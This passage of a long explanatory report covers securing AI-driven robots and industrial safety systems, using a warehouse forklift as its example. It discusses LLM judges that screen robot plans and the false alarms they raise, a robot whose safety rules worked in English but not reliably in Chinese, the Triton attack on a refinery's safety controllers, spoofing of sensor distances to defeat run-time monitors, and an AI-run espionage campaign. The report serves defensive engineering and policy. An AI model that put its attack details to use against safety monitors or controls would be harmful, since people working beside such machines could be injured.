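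To test the judge, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and made dangerous versions by inserting behaviours from a set of 91, including fire hazards, poisoning and the loss of important items. They tried six language models as judges and reported precision (the share of the judge's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful plans that it catches).

When the judges saw each whole plan at once, all six had a precision of at least 0.90, but recall ranged from 0.51 to 0.96, so the worst judge missed about half the harmful plans. Checking step by step helped the three models with the lowest recall catch more harmful plans, but it mainly produced false alarms for the other three. Precision fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Grok-3-mini and from 0.96 to 0.75 for GPT-OSS-120B, while their recall hardly changed. Some judges flagged the robot for merely approaching a bin or throwing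 away clean towels.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real warehouse, where almost every plan is harmless. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful and a judge wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful plan, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of taking plans from the MuTRAP planner, so the results don't show how well PROTEA would catch that attack.

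A judge of this kind is also too slow to approve every movement. If it took two seconds to answer, the forklift would travel four metres in that time. Liu and colleagues suggest using fast geometric checks for each movement and language models for occasional checks of the plan, with closer scrutiny when something looks unusual. A vision-language-action model may produce no plan to check, so the limits would have to apply to the movements themselves, for example as independent caps on force and speed.

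### Ordinary flaws may be enough

An attacker may not need to influence a robot's AI model. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, including its phone app, wireless connections, cloud service and internal software. They found ten weaknesses, only one of which was in the AI model: its conversational safety rules worked in English but not reliably in Chinese.

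The other nine flaws were familiar from ordinary computer security. For example, every robot shared the same secret key, and weak ownership checks let a stranger claim a robot or take it from its owner. Someone with physical access could copy or replace the firmware, the software that runs the robot's hardware. Several of these flaws could let an intruder control the robot's movements even if its model behaved perfectly.

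The study is a good argument against spending the whole security budget on the model. The one-in-ten proportion is less informative, because a count of flaws doesn't show how often attackers would use each one. Huang and colleagues think the Go2 is representative of modern robots, but they tested only that product. A robot whose model reads signs and plans its own routes would give attackers more to exploit.

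Supporters of limits on authority can also reply that their subject includes these flaws. The Wuhan survey lists networks, outside services and the supply chain among its entry points, and a stolen key clearly lets the wrong person command action. But networks and outside services have only two defence records, so researchers seem to have neglected an area where this robot was weak.

The flaws also mean that a company has to protect the forklift's firmware before it can rely on the rule that signs may not open a route, because an intruder who can replace the firmware can delete the rule. Huang and colleagues recommend isolating safety-critical control of movement from the software that users interact with. This is close to separating the planner from the executor, and it would still help after an intruder had taken over the phone app, provided the app could not reach the isolated part.

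### Whether this is access control renamed

Critics can object that this view adds little new. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The industrial standard IEC 62443 already sets some of these limits through its requirements for use control and restricted data flow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals can draw on capability systems, in which a program needs a specific, unforgeable permission for each action, and on information-flow control, which restricts where data may travel and what it may affect.

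One reply is that access control usually checks whoever makes a request, and here that is the planner, which has a valid login and permission to drive even when it is following a notice on the wall. The company could ban the planner from the pedestrian lane entirely, but then the forklift couldn't use the lane when a supervisor had authorized it for a delivery. To allow the supervisor's instruction and block the notice's, the executor needs information about whose authority is behind the request. Information-flow control addresses this problem in ordinary programs, but it is much harder to apply when a language model has mixed the sources together.

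Whether a command is acceptable also depends on physical conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned models, describes an "action-consequence gap" in which the same command can have different results depending on the current state. For example, driving at 2 m/s is fine in an empty aisle but dangerous with a worker 60 cm ahead. Conversely, the survey points out that dependable control can't determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised.

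An access rule can include conditions, such as the distance to the nearest person. But access control can't supply the right distance, which depends on the forklift's speed and brakes, as the braking deadline does.

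## How often cyberattacks have caused physical harm

Suppose the company that owns the forklift can afford only one improvement this year. It could wire the speed limit and emergency stop so that no intruder can change them, or buy a backup for its dispatching computer in case of ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. Specialists who rank security goals by the worst possible outcome would choose the wiring, because a hijacked forklift can kill someone. Ransomware stops businesses every year, so those who rank goals by what attackers have actually done would choose the backup.

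The choice depends partly on a rate that nobody has measured. If ransomware stopped the warehouse once in 20 years and cost $1 million each time, the average loss would be $50,000 a year. A hijacked forklift that killed someone once in 200 years would be an equal risk if the company values preventing a death at $10 million. Ladkin would reject this calculation, since he thinks engineers should not assign probabilities to attacks. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), a yearly count of attacks with physical consequences, also calls it a mistake to model software flaws as probabilities, because an attack that exploits a flaw works every time against the same target. Past cases can still show how much harm attackers have done and how they did it.

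### Attackers who operated the equipment

In early 2000, Vitek Boden used a laptop and a radio to send commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia. He had worked for the firm that installed the system, and the local council had turned him down for a job. Pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. False commands caused the harm, and the staff's loss of monitoring made it worse.

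Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, sent false commands that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and hid the change by showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges.

On 23 December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity companies used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The intruders also disabled communication equipment so that staff could not close the breakers remotely, which prolonged the blackout because crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand. A year later, attackers used a program to send the commands automatically and cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

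The attack on a dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway in April 2025 needed much less skill. According to Ginter and colleagues, the attackers exploited a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the internet. They opened a valve, which released an extra 497 litres of water a second for four hours. The river below can carry 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow used about 2.5% of its capacity and endangered nobody.

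Nobody is known to have been injured in any of these attacks, although in each one the attackers made real equipment do something its owners did not want. In the 2017 Triton attack, the attackers even reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and again nobody was hurt.

### Attackers who locked the operators out

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled monitoring and control equipment at more than 30 small wind and solar sites in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Ginter and colleagues, who attribute the attack to Russia, write that the attackers had broken in months earlier and had administrator rights on the firewall at every site. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some devices and deleted essential files from others.

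The operators lost control of equipment, but electricity and heat kept flowing. Poland's computer emergency response team concluded that losing all 30 sites at once would not have affected the national grid. Ginter and colleagues therefore call the attack a near miss and leave it out of their yearly total. A count of physical consequences can thus omit an attack that got deep into the equipment.

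The attacks on American water utilities in 2026 also worked mainly by taking control away from the staff. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some utilities then lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. At least one utility also found that its control programs had changed, which is closer to a false command.

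In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the city supplied residents from its water tower while staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers got the water flowing again by taking manual control of the pump. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly advised residents to boil their water as a precaution after a pumping station failure that involved a loss of control.

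The effects depended on what each computer did and on whether staff could run the equipment by hand. This fits Krotofil's view that operators need another way to control a process when they lose the usual one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

The size of the campaign is less certain:

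- On 30 July, the FBI knew of incidents in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) took its higher figure from unnamed sources.
- CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). It added that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.
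- In October, Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, put the number at hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states.
- In December, McLaughlin (2026), in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, reported that the hackers had hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

These figures measure different things, since a targeted system may have kept working and one utility can own many devices. But they consistently show that the campaign was very broad and its physical effects were mostly brief.

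It is also uncertain who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump said he didn't think it was an Iranian attack, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guard, claimed responsibility, but CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* notes that Iranian groups often make exaggerated or false claims about the effects of attacks. CSIS also lists an Iranian attempt in April 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine level. If that account is right, some attackers may want to injure people, despite the lack of injuries so far.

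### What the yearly count includes

Ginter and colleagues found 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Their count comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, and ICS STRIVE, a public collection of industrial incidents. They count only deliberate attacks that appear in public sources and had a physical effect, such as lost production, damaged equipment or an injury. The attacks must also concern manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure, including transport. They exclude hospitals, so the count would not include the deaths that some researchers link to hospital ransomware.

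"Physical consequences" covers a wide range. The 2025 list includes a German napkin factory that went bankrupt after a three-week shutdown, a US military attack that stopped Iran from launching missiles at American aircraft, and a maker of crystal awards that delivered 3% of its orders late. The 57 entries include no mention of an injury.

Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, an independent review of the count, broke the totals down by attacker. The last category is what remains after subtracting the others:

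| Attacker | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware criminals | 45 | 23 |
| Hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) | 1 | 11 |
| Governments | 6 | 3 |
| Unknown | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 57 |

Known ransomware thus made up about 40% of the cases in 2025. Ginter and colleagues think most of the unknown cases were ransomware too, and if all of them were, the share would be about 75%. (Their published list labels 24 cases as ransomware, one more than Peterson counted, which hardly changes either percentage.)

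Ransomware often stops a factory without infecting its machines. When criminals broke into the business network of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, its plants shut down for up to five weeks, partly because the company could no longer order parts automatically. Ginter and colleagues estimate the cost to the British economy at up to $2.5 billion.

In earlier years, about 30% of the attacks counted had directly compromised industrial control equipment. In another 30%, companies shut down as a precaution, and in another 30%, production depended on an office computer that the attack had disabled. In the remaining 10%, operations stopped because a supplier or customer was disrupted. About 70% of the stoppages were therefore indirect. There is no comparable figure for 2025, because 65% of the public accounts did not explain how the attack had stopped operations.

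According to the descriptions in the list, attackers clearly changed how water or power equipment worked in only three of the 57 cases: the Norwegian dam, a small Polish hydroelectric plant and a Canadian water utility. Ranking security goals by this record would put the backup for the dispatching computer well ahead of the tamper-proof speed limit.

### How far to trust the count

Waterfall has a commercial reason to make the threat look large, because it sells hardware that physically prevents messages from entering an industrial network, and its report recommends that kind of protection. Peterson credits the compilers with leading with the decline, but he objects to their statement that attacks by governments and hacktivists had doubled. The combined number rose from 7 to 14, while attacks by governments alone fell by half.

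The count can depend even more on whether the unit is an incident or an affected site. In the previous edition, Waterfall Security emphasised that the number of affected sites had risen by 146%, from 412 in 2023 to 1,015 in 2024. Peterson points out that three incidents accounted for 94% of the 2024 total, with 600, 200 and 156 sites. The 2026 water attacks could similarly count as one incident or as hundreds.

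Official German figures provide a partial check. Germany requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks that could affect it, including thefts of data. In the industries that Ginter and colleagues track, these reports rose by 40% in 2023, by 52% in 2024 and by 6% in the year to mid-2025, so they more than doubled in three years. Peterson says the number of incidents with physical effects has stayed largely unchanged since 2022. Both can be true, because most reported attacks may never reach a machine, but the German figures are no sign that attackers are losing interest.

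Many cases could also be missing from the count. Regulators usually keep the reports they receive confidential, and company lawyers may advise disclosing as little as possible. Ginter and colleagues accept that their count is too low but doubt that many serious cases stay hidden, because people notice events such as power outages. They cite a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 330 respondents reported only about ten outages or degraded engineering systems in a year.

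The survey's ten out of 330 is about 3%. If 3% of industrial organisations had such an incident each year, a world total of 57 would imply that only about 1,900 of these organisations exist, and there are far more. This suggests that the public record misses most of the small cases. But the survey included accidents by staff, and its respondents may not be typical, so it is weaker support than it looks and doesn't show that disasters go unreported.

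### Oldsmar

A well-known case can also turn out not to be an attack. In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. A plant operator had reportedly watched the cursor move across his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once, and nobody was harmed.

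In 2023, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that an employee had probably made the change at the city's water plant by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused it. The story had already spread around the world as proof that hackers were trying to kill people through their tap water.

The Oldsmar incident should therefore not count as evidence of how often attackers try to poison water. It is still useful to engineers who start from the harm they want to prevent, because the software accepted a dose 111 times the normal one. A fixed upper limit would have prevented that, whether an intruder or a careless employee entered the dose.

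Attacks can also be mistaken for malfunctions. Staff at Maroochy first blamed the trouble on faults in their new system, and Stuxnet made sabotage look like unreliable centrifuges. If a hijacked machine injured someone, investigators might attribute the injury to a malfunction.

### Injuries from hijacked robots

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker taking over a robot and injuring someone with it. In 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, shouted abuse through their speakers and used one to chase a dog, but these robots are too small and slow to do much damage. In an experiment, Quarta and colleagues took over an industrial arm that could have injured someone.

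The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that injuries from cyberattacks are rare. The evidence would be stronger if people routinely looked for such cases, but few of the robot networks in Quarta and colleagues' survey had ever had a security audit. An accident investigator who checks the brake and the scanner but not the controller's access records would miss an intruder.

### Whether the past is a good guide

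People who would rank security goals by the record of past attacks attribute the small number of injuries to attackers' motives and to the systems themselves. Criminals want payment, and a death would bring more police attention but no more money. Hacktivists mostly want publicity. Physical processes also tend to have some slack, such as the water stored in Braham's tower, and staff can often run them by hand.

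The last part of this explanation applies poorly to the forklift. The river below the Norwegian dam could carry about 40 times the extra water, but the forklift has only half a metre to spare when its scanner detects a person, and nobody can take manual control of it in a quarter of a second. Most of the known attacks were on equipment that gave people time to respond, so they are a better guide to the safety of water plants than of robots working beside people.

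The record also can't show what attackers could do with access they haven't used. McLaughlin describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with links to China that has hidden inside American infrastructure for years and could use its access in a war. Ginter and colleagues expect governments to use the cheapest tool that will work and keep better ones in reserve.

Attackers also need less and less skill. Those in the water campaign mostly looked for devices exposed to the internet that still had their default passwords, and Greig reports that AI has rapidly lowered the barrier to more sophisticated attacks. Ginter and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the steps, as estimated by the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026, they knew of no public report of an AI independently attacking industrial equipment. The drop in required skill is a good reason to expect more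 break-ins, but the evidence that it will lead to more injuries is still indirect.

The two ways of ranking goals lead to the same advice about cheap measures. Taking controllers off the public internet and changing default passwords would have blocked the easiest route into the Norwegian dam and many of the American water systems, and would also make a forklift harder to hijack. The rankings differ on expensive measures. The record of past attacks is a sensible guide to spending if a mistake would cost only money, but it is a poor reason to leave out a speed limit that could save a worker's life, especially if the limit also protects against ordinary faults.

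Better data could narrow the disagreement. Regulators could publish anonymised incident reports that state whether the harm came from a false command, a loss of control or a precautionary shutdown, and whether anyone was hurt. They could include near misses like the one in Poland. Whenever a robot injures someone, investigators could preserve its software and access records and check them for intrusion. Researchers would also need to know how many machines are in use to calculate an injury rate.

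Even a count of zero in such data would put an upper limit on the injury rate. If investigators found no injuries from attacks in N machine-years, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 3/N per machine per year. For a million forklift-years without an injury, the limit would be about three injuries per million forklifts per year. But this formula assumes that injuries occur independently across machines. That assumption fails for 10,000 forklifts with the same software flaw, because one attacker could hijack them all on the same day.

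## Whether safety equipment still protects when computers are compromised

Many machines have a safety device whose only function is to stop them before they injure someone. If that device works whatever an intruder does to the other computers, someone who hijacks a warehouse forklift can disrupt deliveries but can't use it to run anyone over. Security staff can then concentrate on keeping the warehouse running. If an intruder can reach the device, its integrity becomes the first thing to protect, ahead of the dispatching computer and the stock records.

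Engineers who trust a safety device point out that it is separate from the rest of the machine, simpler, and thoroughly tested. Sceptics reply that most of those tests checked for random faults, and that many safety devices are now programmable computers on a network.

### Layers of protection

Safety engineers put several layers between a fault and an injury:

| Layer | In a refinery | On the forklift | What an intruder needs to defeat it |
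|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | Keeps pressure and temperature at chosen values | Follows the route and sets the speed | Access to the control network |
| Safety controller | Shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit | Cuts the motor and brakes when the scanner detects a person within 1.5 metres | Access to its program or to the sensors it relies on |
| Mechanical limit | A relief valve lets out excess pressure | Gearing caps the speed | Usually physical access |

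In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) recommend physical barriers such as relief valves, dikes around hazardous material and remote sites for dangerous equipment. They also note that safety systems can use relays, which are electrical switches wired together to follow a fixed rule, and that these carry less risk of cyberattack than software.

The fixed rule is also the drawback of relays. A programmable safety controller can shorten the forklift's detection zone in a narrow aisle, so that the forklift doesn't stop for every rack, and can report its own faults to maintenance staff. These functions are useful, but each requires software that somebody can change or a connection that somebody can misuse.

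### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose the forklift's ordinary controller fails to brake for a person once in every 1,000 times, and the safety controller fails once in every 1,000 times it has to step in. If the failures are independent, the two rates multiply, as they did for the scanner and the bumper, and both controllers fail once in a million times.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. If p is the failure rate of each layer and β is the shared fraction, the probability becomes

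βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1/1,000 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 1 in 10,000 and the independent failures less than 1 in a million. The forklift would therefore hit people about 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, and almost all of that risk would come from the power supply.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as dependencies that redundant parts may share. An attacker could also exploit a shared password or the laptop that technicians use to maintain both controllers.

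β, the fraction of failures that affect redundant channels together, doesn't account for an intruder who looks for shared weaknesses on purpose. Pentikäinen and colleagues note that a long history of use doesn't guarantee security either. Ten years without a failure is good evidence that a safety controller's parts are reliable, but if no one has tried to break in, it is almost no evidence that the controller would withstand an intruder.

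### Triton

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery. E&E News identifies the refinery as Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Its account is based partly on anonymous sources and unpublished documents. Jeffries and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the company had not identified itself and that no outside party had identified it with confidence.

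The controllers were Triconex units made by the French industrial equipment supplier Schneider Electric. They monitor the process for unsafe conditions and shut it down without needing human approval. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led one of the investigations, said the worst case at such a plant was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion.

The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers, according to the security firm Mandiant, cited by Jeffries and colleagues. They moved from there to the control network and then to the safety system, which the refinery had not properly separated from the other networks. A physical key on each controller determines whether it accepts a new program. The intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, but E&E News reports that they compromised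 at least six.

In June, one of the controllers shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, took it to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped, although the operators saw nothing abnormal on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the investigators searched more widely and found Triton. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

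The attackers' mistakes seem to have caused the shutdown. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), software bugs in Triton produced an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reported a more specific finding by FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, that a validation check between redundant units had failed. FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant down inadvertently while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

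The FBI reports that Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, which could have led to serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. Triton could have removed the protection against an explosion, though it would not have caused one by itself. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to operate normally. No court has tested that allegation, and E&E News wrote in 2019 that the intruders' ultimate goal was still unknown.

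The FBI says that after the shutdown, the group broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 the group tried and failed to hack an American company with similar refineries. FireEye also found the group at a second critical infrastructure facility.

Both sides of the disagreement can cite this case. The safety controllers stopped the plant when their internal checks failed, as a fail-safe design should, and no one was injured. But the checks caught a faulty version of Triton, and Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton can do what its makers intended. E&E News adds that the investigators believed the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system. If so, the same people could have raised the pressure and disabled the shutdown meant to respond to it. The one-in-a-million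 figure assumes that a dangerous rise in pressure and a failed shutdown are independent events.

The case is therefore stronger evidence for the sceptics, although it doesn't show that independence is unachievable. The refinery already had a physical key to prevent reprogramming, but lost that protection by leaving controllers in program mode. The FBI advises plants to audit the keys regularly and to show operators an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. It also recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way gateway for any data that other computers need. Such a gateway would let maintenance staff read a controller's fault reports without letting anyone send commands back through it.

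The company also had two months' warning from the June shutdown but didn't recognise it. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they handle system faults. Operators have good reason to do so when a safety device trips for no apparent reason.

### Monitors that override an untrusted controller

Refineries can often use fixed limits on pressure and temperature, but a forklift's safe speed depends on how much clear floor is ahead. Engineers can handle this with a run-time monitor, a small program that checks the machine's state many times a second and overrides the main controller when necessary. As long as the monitor works, the machine can stay safe even if the main controller is too complex to verify or an intruder has taken it over.

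The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, can keep the machine safe but may perform poorly. A decision program switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

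On the forklift, a learned model might choose the speed, while the simple controller only applies the brake. If the decision program runs every tenth of a second, the forklift can travel 20 cm between checks. The program therefore has to switch to the simple controller when the clear distance falls to 1.2 metres, which is the 1-metre stopping distance at full speed plus those 20 cm.

A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It assigns each state a number h, which is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For the forklift, h can be the clear distance d minus the stopping distance:

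h = d − v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the maximum braking of 2 m/s². The monitor then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

If the person ahead is standing still, the clear distance falls at the rate v. Writing u for the forklift's acceleration, dh/dt is −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

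u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the monitor would set these limits:

| Clear distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0, so the forklift may hold its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s², or half braking |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s², or full braking |

The rule never requires more than full braking while h is positive or zero, so the forklift can always brake hard enough to satisfy it. This mathematically guarantees that no command from the main controller can make the forklift hit a stationary person, whether the command came from a fault, a badly trained model or an intruder.

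The guarantee holds only if the brakes deliver 2 m/s² with a heavy load on a wet floor, and the monitor has its own protected memory and final control over the motor. Feng and colleagues recommend combining run-time monitors with hardware safeguards, which would still offer some protection if the monitor's software failed.

### When the monitor has the wrong distance

The monitor also depends on the veracity of its sensor data. If we ignore reaction time, the highest speed from which the forklift can stop within a clear distance d is

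v = √(2ad)

With one metre of clear space, the monitor allows √(2 × 2 × 1), or 2 m/s. If an attacker makes the scanner report three metres, the monitor allows √(2 × 2 × 3), or about 3.46 m/s. At that speed the forklift needs three metres to stop. If it started braking one metre from a person, it would hit them at about 2.8 m/s.

The monitor's mathematical proof would still be valid, because it concerns only the distance the monitor received. RoboGuard has the same weakness when its map is wrong.

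Gearing that capped the forklift at 2 m/s would reduce the harm without preventing it. If every reading were two metres too long, the monitor would still register two metres of clear floor at the moment of impact, and the forklift would hit the person at its full 2 m/s, with half the energy of the collision at 2.8 m/s. A bumper switch wired directly to the brake would cut the power on contact, and a second sensor of a different kind could reveal the false distance before the collision.

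Reaction time lowers the maximum safe speed further. If the brake takes 0.25 seconds to engage, the forklift can stop within one metre only at speeds up to about 1.56 m/s, so a monitor that allowed 2 m/s would be unsafe even with an uncompromised scanner.

### What the rules demand

ISO 10218:2025, the current international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects a robot's safety. Feng and colleagues place ISO 10218 in a tradition that defines safety as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults, so even this limited addition is a significant change. The standard covers robot arms and their installation. Driverless trucks such as the forklift have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4.

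The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to both. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, "does not lead to a hazardous situation", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Under the same section, manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and machines must collect evidence of changes to their software.

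The Regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machines, which come close to requiring an independent safety function:

- The control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives an order.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- The supervisor can do these things only with a direct or indirect view of the machine's movement and working area, and only while its protective devices are operational.
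- The machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.

An intruder who stole the supervisor's login could therefore restart a compliant forklift but could not override its scanner. The Regulation also forbids the machine from operating when the supervisory function is inactive, so cutting the connection could halt the warehouse.

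These rules apply from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a comparison of the dates by IBF Solutions shows. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 to fit better with its AI Act, but a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the starting date did not change. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lets the European Commission add AI Act requirements to the machinery rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives vision systems that detect people as an example of equipment to which both laws could apply.

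Manufacturers had asked for more time. In their *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine tool makers' association CECIMO and other industry groups warn that companies may interpret the requirements differently because they overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act. According to IBF Solutions, the groups wanted to delay the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when that act applies in full. They argued that technical standards would arrive only at the end of 2026 and remain vague, and that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access were already well known and that companies unwilling to prepare would not do so with more time.

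The manufacturers have a point about standards, since it is hard to design a product to a specification that doesn't exist yet. But the two laws overlap less than their complaint suggests. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including baby monitors and smartwatches, and its requirements include protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and functions. The Machinery Regulation's requirements are based on preventing hazardous situations. A corrupted braking distance would matter under both laws, but a stolen warehouse map could be a failure under the Cyber Resilience Act and irrelevant under the Machinery Regulation.

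### Patching quickly and recertifying safety software

Part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports. They must also file a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These deadlines are for reporting a flaw, but they also put pressure on manufacturers to fix it.

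Safety engineers have reason to update software more slowly. They test and certify a particular version, and even a small change can affect the timing of the brake. A faulty update could also disable a safety function on every forklift in a fleet on the same day. Security specialists worry that leaving a version unchanged for years gives attackers more time to study it.

Safety controllers can remain vulnerable long after an attack. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, about ten months after the August 2017 Triton shutdown. In March 2022, the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use.

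A company can reduce the danger from a security flaw while engineers test the patch. Suppose a flaw lets an intruder delay the forklift's brake by up to one second. At 2 m/s, the forklift would then need three metres to stop, but the scanner triggers the brake at 1.5 metres. At 1 m/s it would need only 1.25 metres, so a mechanical speed limit would keep it safe until the patch was ready, though deliveries would be slower. If the flaw could be exploited only remotely, the company could instead disconnect the safety controller from the network.

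Running the safety function on its own processor can also make the conflict rarer, because engineers can then patch the forklift's route planner or network software without touching certified code. Sha and his colleagues originally promoted Simplex partly as a way to upgrade complex control software while a simple controller guarded against mistakes in the new version.

The Machinery Regulation is compatible with this approach. Under the regulation, a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment of the machine. A software change counts as one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A manufacturer that plans for security updates and tests their effects should usually be able to avoid a new assessment.

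### Tests that would show independence

Directly testing a claim that both layers fail together only once in a million trials is impractical. By the same 3/N rule that applies to injury rates, engineers would need about three million trials without a joint failure, which would take 5.7 years at one trial a minute, day and night. Testing each layer separately to a rate of one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 trials per layer, but engineers can multiply the two results only if they already know that the layers fail independently.

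They therefore have to test independence itself, and for an attack this means looking for anything that would let one person defeat both layers:

- Give testers full control of the forklift's ordinary controller and the dispatching computer, and ask them to prevent or delay a safety stop. The brake should still engage within 0.25 seconds of detection.
- Trace everything the layers share, including power, clocks, networks, software libraries, passwords and maintenance laptops. Disable or corrupt each shared item in turn and check that at least one layer still works.
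- Try to change the safety program over the network, first with the key in its normal position and then in program mode. The first attempt should fail, and the second should set off an alarm.
- Feed the scanner false distances and check whether another sensor reveals the error before the forklift gets too close to someone.
- Repeat the relevant tests after every update, since a new diagnostic connection could join two layers that used to be separate.

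Engineers could quantify the results of these tests with Feng and colleagues' measures of interlock response time and fallback success. The faults they introduce should include deliberate combinations, such as losing the scanner and the bumper together.

A failed test proves that the layers depend on each other, but a passed test doesn't prove they are independent, because the testers may have missed a connection in the time they had. A pass is most convincing when the testers are skilled, have the design documents and did not build the machine. Mechanical limits need much less of this testing because they have no software to search for flaws. Engineers still have to check that the gearing caps the speed under load and that nobody can easily remove it.

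## Whether stopping is a safe response for road vehicles and trains

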